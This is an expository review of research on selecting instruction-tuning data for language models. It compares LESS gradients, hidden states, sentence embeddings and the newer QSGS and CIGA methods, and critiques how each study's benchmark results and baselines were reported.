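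Test scores only partly agreed with the loss. With LESS gradients, closer bands gave better scores on four of the five tasks. But in the closest band, the one a selection method would use, sentence embeddings beat LESS on four of the five tasks despite a much higher query loss. When Nayak and colleagues split the closest band into ten again, LESS still sorted the finer bands by loss, but their test scores were similar. Xia and colleagues had suggested a possible reason in 2024, which is that the loss measures how well the model predicts each token of a written-out answer, while the test checks whether the final answer is right.

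The next experiment kept round-robin fixed and varied the representation and the budget. LESS gave the lowest query loss on all tasks and the best test scores on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro. Hidden states did best on GSM8K, and random selection was competitive on the Python task at larger budgets. LESS chose shorter examples than hidden states and embeddings did, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that the longer examples help explain why those two methods continued to perform well as the budget grew.

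They then kept the LESS gradients and varied the selection rule. Round-robin tended to do best at small budgets. Unbalanced optimal transport and KNN-KDE did better at large ones, where round-robin has to take distant examples for every query. The doubly greedy rule did worst on three of the five tasks, and they suggest that it covers only some of the queries, as in the example above. They applied this rule to single queries instead of LESS's group averages, so the comparison isn't quite a test of the original LESS. Still, the choice of rule is a plausible reason for LESS's weak results in some comparisons.

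Random selection usually did worse than targeted selection at small budgets, but at larger ones it often matched or beat many of the selection methods on TydiQA and MMLU-Pro. The largest budget was only 5% of the pool, the share at which Xia and colleagues had reported their gains.

The trends also weakened when Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments on 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more maths, code and multilingual data. LESS distance still predicted query loss, but hidden states and embeddings now matched or beat LESS on BBH, GSM8K and the Python task. LESS kept its lead only on TydiQA, and no picking rule was consistently best at any budget. They took random selection's strong results as a sign that both pools were already well curated, which leaves less for a selection method to remove.

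They also ran both pools with four newer models: Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. Some rankings carried over. On the Tülu 2 pool, for example, LESS with round-robin was also best on BBH for Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. But the link between distance and test scores was weaker for SmolLM3 and Qwen3 on BBH and the Python task. On MMLU-Pro, the untuned Qwen3 beat every version trained on selected data. The pool may contain nothing that would improve the model on that test, or the test questions may have leaked into its pretraining data, and in either case a better selection method wouldn't have helped.

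### Selecting with a much smaller model

LESS takes a lot of compute because it computes a gradient for every pool example. Nayak and colleagues computed these gradients with small proxy models instead, then trained Llama 2 7B on the selected examples. Two versions of SmolLM with 135 million parameters, about a fiftieth of Llama's size, matched or beat random selection on all five tasks. When more examples were selected, small proxies did better than Llama 2 7B's own gradients on three of the five. But Pythia 160M, of about the same size, did no better than random selection on several tasks. They found no clear link between how well a proxy worked and how much text it had been trained on, so someone choosing a proxy would have to test it.

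Xia and colleagues claimed that a model with 14 million parameters can select data for much larger ones, but their own results on TydiQA don't support this well. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 27.2 whether it was trained on the 14-million-parameter model's selection or on random data. It scored 30.9 with data selected by a one-billion-parameter model and 35.5 with the whole pool.

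Computing hidden states takes only a forward pass, and they seem to transfer between models. Ivison and colleagues had each of eight models select data for all eight, and the selectors' average scores ranged only from 60.5 to 63.0. The smallest selector, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 61.9. The best was Llama 2 7B, which scored higher than models ten times its size.

### New methods in 2026

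Most new methods try to fix a specific weakness in LESS. *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues, 2026) addresses duplicates. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) addresses LESS's sensitivity to how the queries are worded. Both papers report gains over LESS, but neither includes the untuned model in its comparisons.

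| Study | Random subset | Whole pool | Untuned model | Query set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ivison and colleagues | yes | yes, for the seven tasks together | no | no |
| Nayak and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |
| Zhao and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gu and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |

Zhao and colleagues' method, QSGS, gives each candidate credit for its influence on all the queries and subtracts a penalty for its similarity to the examples already chosen:

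$$\Delta(x \mid S) = \sum_{q \in Q} \mathcal{I}(x, q) \;-\; 2\lambda \sum_{x' \in S} w(x, x')$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the LESS influence score, $w$ is the similarity of two gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method repeatedly adds the candidate with the highest value. It then finds the part of the query gradient that the chosen examples don't reproduce, has the warm-up model write new examples, and adds up to ten whose gradients point in that direction.

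The QSGS experiments used the same pool and tasks as Xia and colleagues but a budget of only 0.5%, or about 1,350 examples. QSGS beat LESS in all nine combinations of model and test, by 1.6 points on average. On MMLU with Llama 2 7B, its lead grew as the budget shrank, from 0.9 points at 5% to 2.2 at 1% and 2.7 at 0.5%, which fits the idea that duplicates do more harm when the budget is small. The penalty accounted for most of the gain, raising accuracy from 45.9% to 47.4%, and the written examples raised it to 47.9%. Facility location, the function behind FLQMI, did worse than a plain ranking because about ten examples were enough to cover the small query set.

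The claim that training on 0.5% of the data matches training on the whole pool holds only for Mistral, where QSGS scored 60.4, 57.5 and 53.2 on MMLU, TydiQA and BBH, compared with 60.4, 57.7 and 53.0 for the whole pool. With Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, QSGS scored 1.7 to 3.7 points lower than the whole pool. Matching the whole pool is also a weak result if training on it made the model worse. Zhao and colleagues report the same whole-pool scores for Mistral as Xia and colleagues, who put the untuned Mistral at 62.4 on MMLU and 54.9 on BBH, higher than QSGS on both.

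QSGS also needs a warm-up model trained on a random 5% of the pool, ten times as much data as QSGS selects. Xia and colleagues report scores for models trained on a random 5%, and QSGS scored only 0.3 points higher on average across Llama 2 7B and Mistral. It scored lower on TydiQA with Llama and on BBH with Mistral. So someone who has trained the warm-up model could keep it and do about as well without any selection. Some of the comparison figures also need care, because four of the nine scores that Zhao and colleagues give for three simpler methods on Llama 2 7B are identical to scores that Xia and colleagues reported for ten times as much data.

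Gu and colleagues reworded the queries in five ways without changing their content, and ran LESS with each version. They compared the selected subsets by Jaccard similarity, the number of examples two subsets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 48% for Llama 2 7B and 40% for Qwen3 4B. For GSM8K with Qwen3 it was 13%, so the subsets selected with two wordings of the same eight or so problems shared less than a quarter of their examples. This instability is a concern for anyone trying to interpret which examples a gradient method picks.

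The CIGA method uses the gradient from a single layer, chosen because its gradients are large and change little with rewording. It combines the gradient-based ranking with one based on sentence embeddings. The average Jaccard similarity rose to 58% and 49%, and selection time on one graphics processor fell from 74 hours to 21.

CIGA also gave better models than LESS. Training on the 5% of a 330,000-example pool that CIGA selected beat training on a random subset by an average of 2.1 points across five tests for Llama 2 7B and 1.0 for Qwen3. For Llama 2 7B, training on the whole pool was better than either, at 2.5 points above random selection. For Qwen3, it was 1.1 points below random selection and 2.2 below CIGA. Nearly all of this disadvantage came from TydiQA, where the model trained on the whole pool scored 66.3 and the one trained on a random subset scored 73.2. On the other four tests,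 the whole pool matched or beat random selection.

TydiQA also accounted for more than 60% of CIGA's average gain for Llama, and Gu and colleagues chose the method's two settings on that test. With the other values they tried for the setting that controls the choice of layer, the average gain would have been between 1.0 and 1.3 points instead of 2.1. Their runs also failed to reproduce some of LESS's original results. With Llama 2 7B, LESS beat random selection by five points on TydiQA but did slightly worse than random on MMLU and almost two points worse on BBH. This may be because they used a different pool and shorter training than in the original LESS experiments. They may also have run a weaker version of LESS, since their main text describes gradients from four checkpoints and their appendix only one.

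Another proposal, which needs no gradients, shows the model a candidate as a single worked example in the prompt and scores it by how the loss changes. Gu and colleagues describe this approach as effective, but neither they nor Zhao and colleagues compared their methods with it. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) still uses hidden states but compresses them to fewer dimensions. For one base model, training on 70,000 to 100,000 examples selected this way from a pool of two million scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than training on the whole pool and about 1.5 points higher than RDS+, which therefore did worse than the whole pool.

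The pool that Gu and colleagues used contains GSM8K's own 7,473 training problems, so they could have built an expert subset for that test by selecting the dataset by name, but they didn't report one. Llama 2 7B scored 17.3 on GSM8K when trained on a random 5% of the pool, 17.6 with LESS, 19.6 with CIGA, 21.9 with plain embedding similarity and 25.2 with the whole pool. A 5% budget is about 16,500 examples, enough to include all the GSM8K training problems. If those problems explain the whole pool's lead, the gradient methods must have missed many of them.
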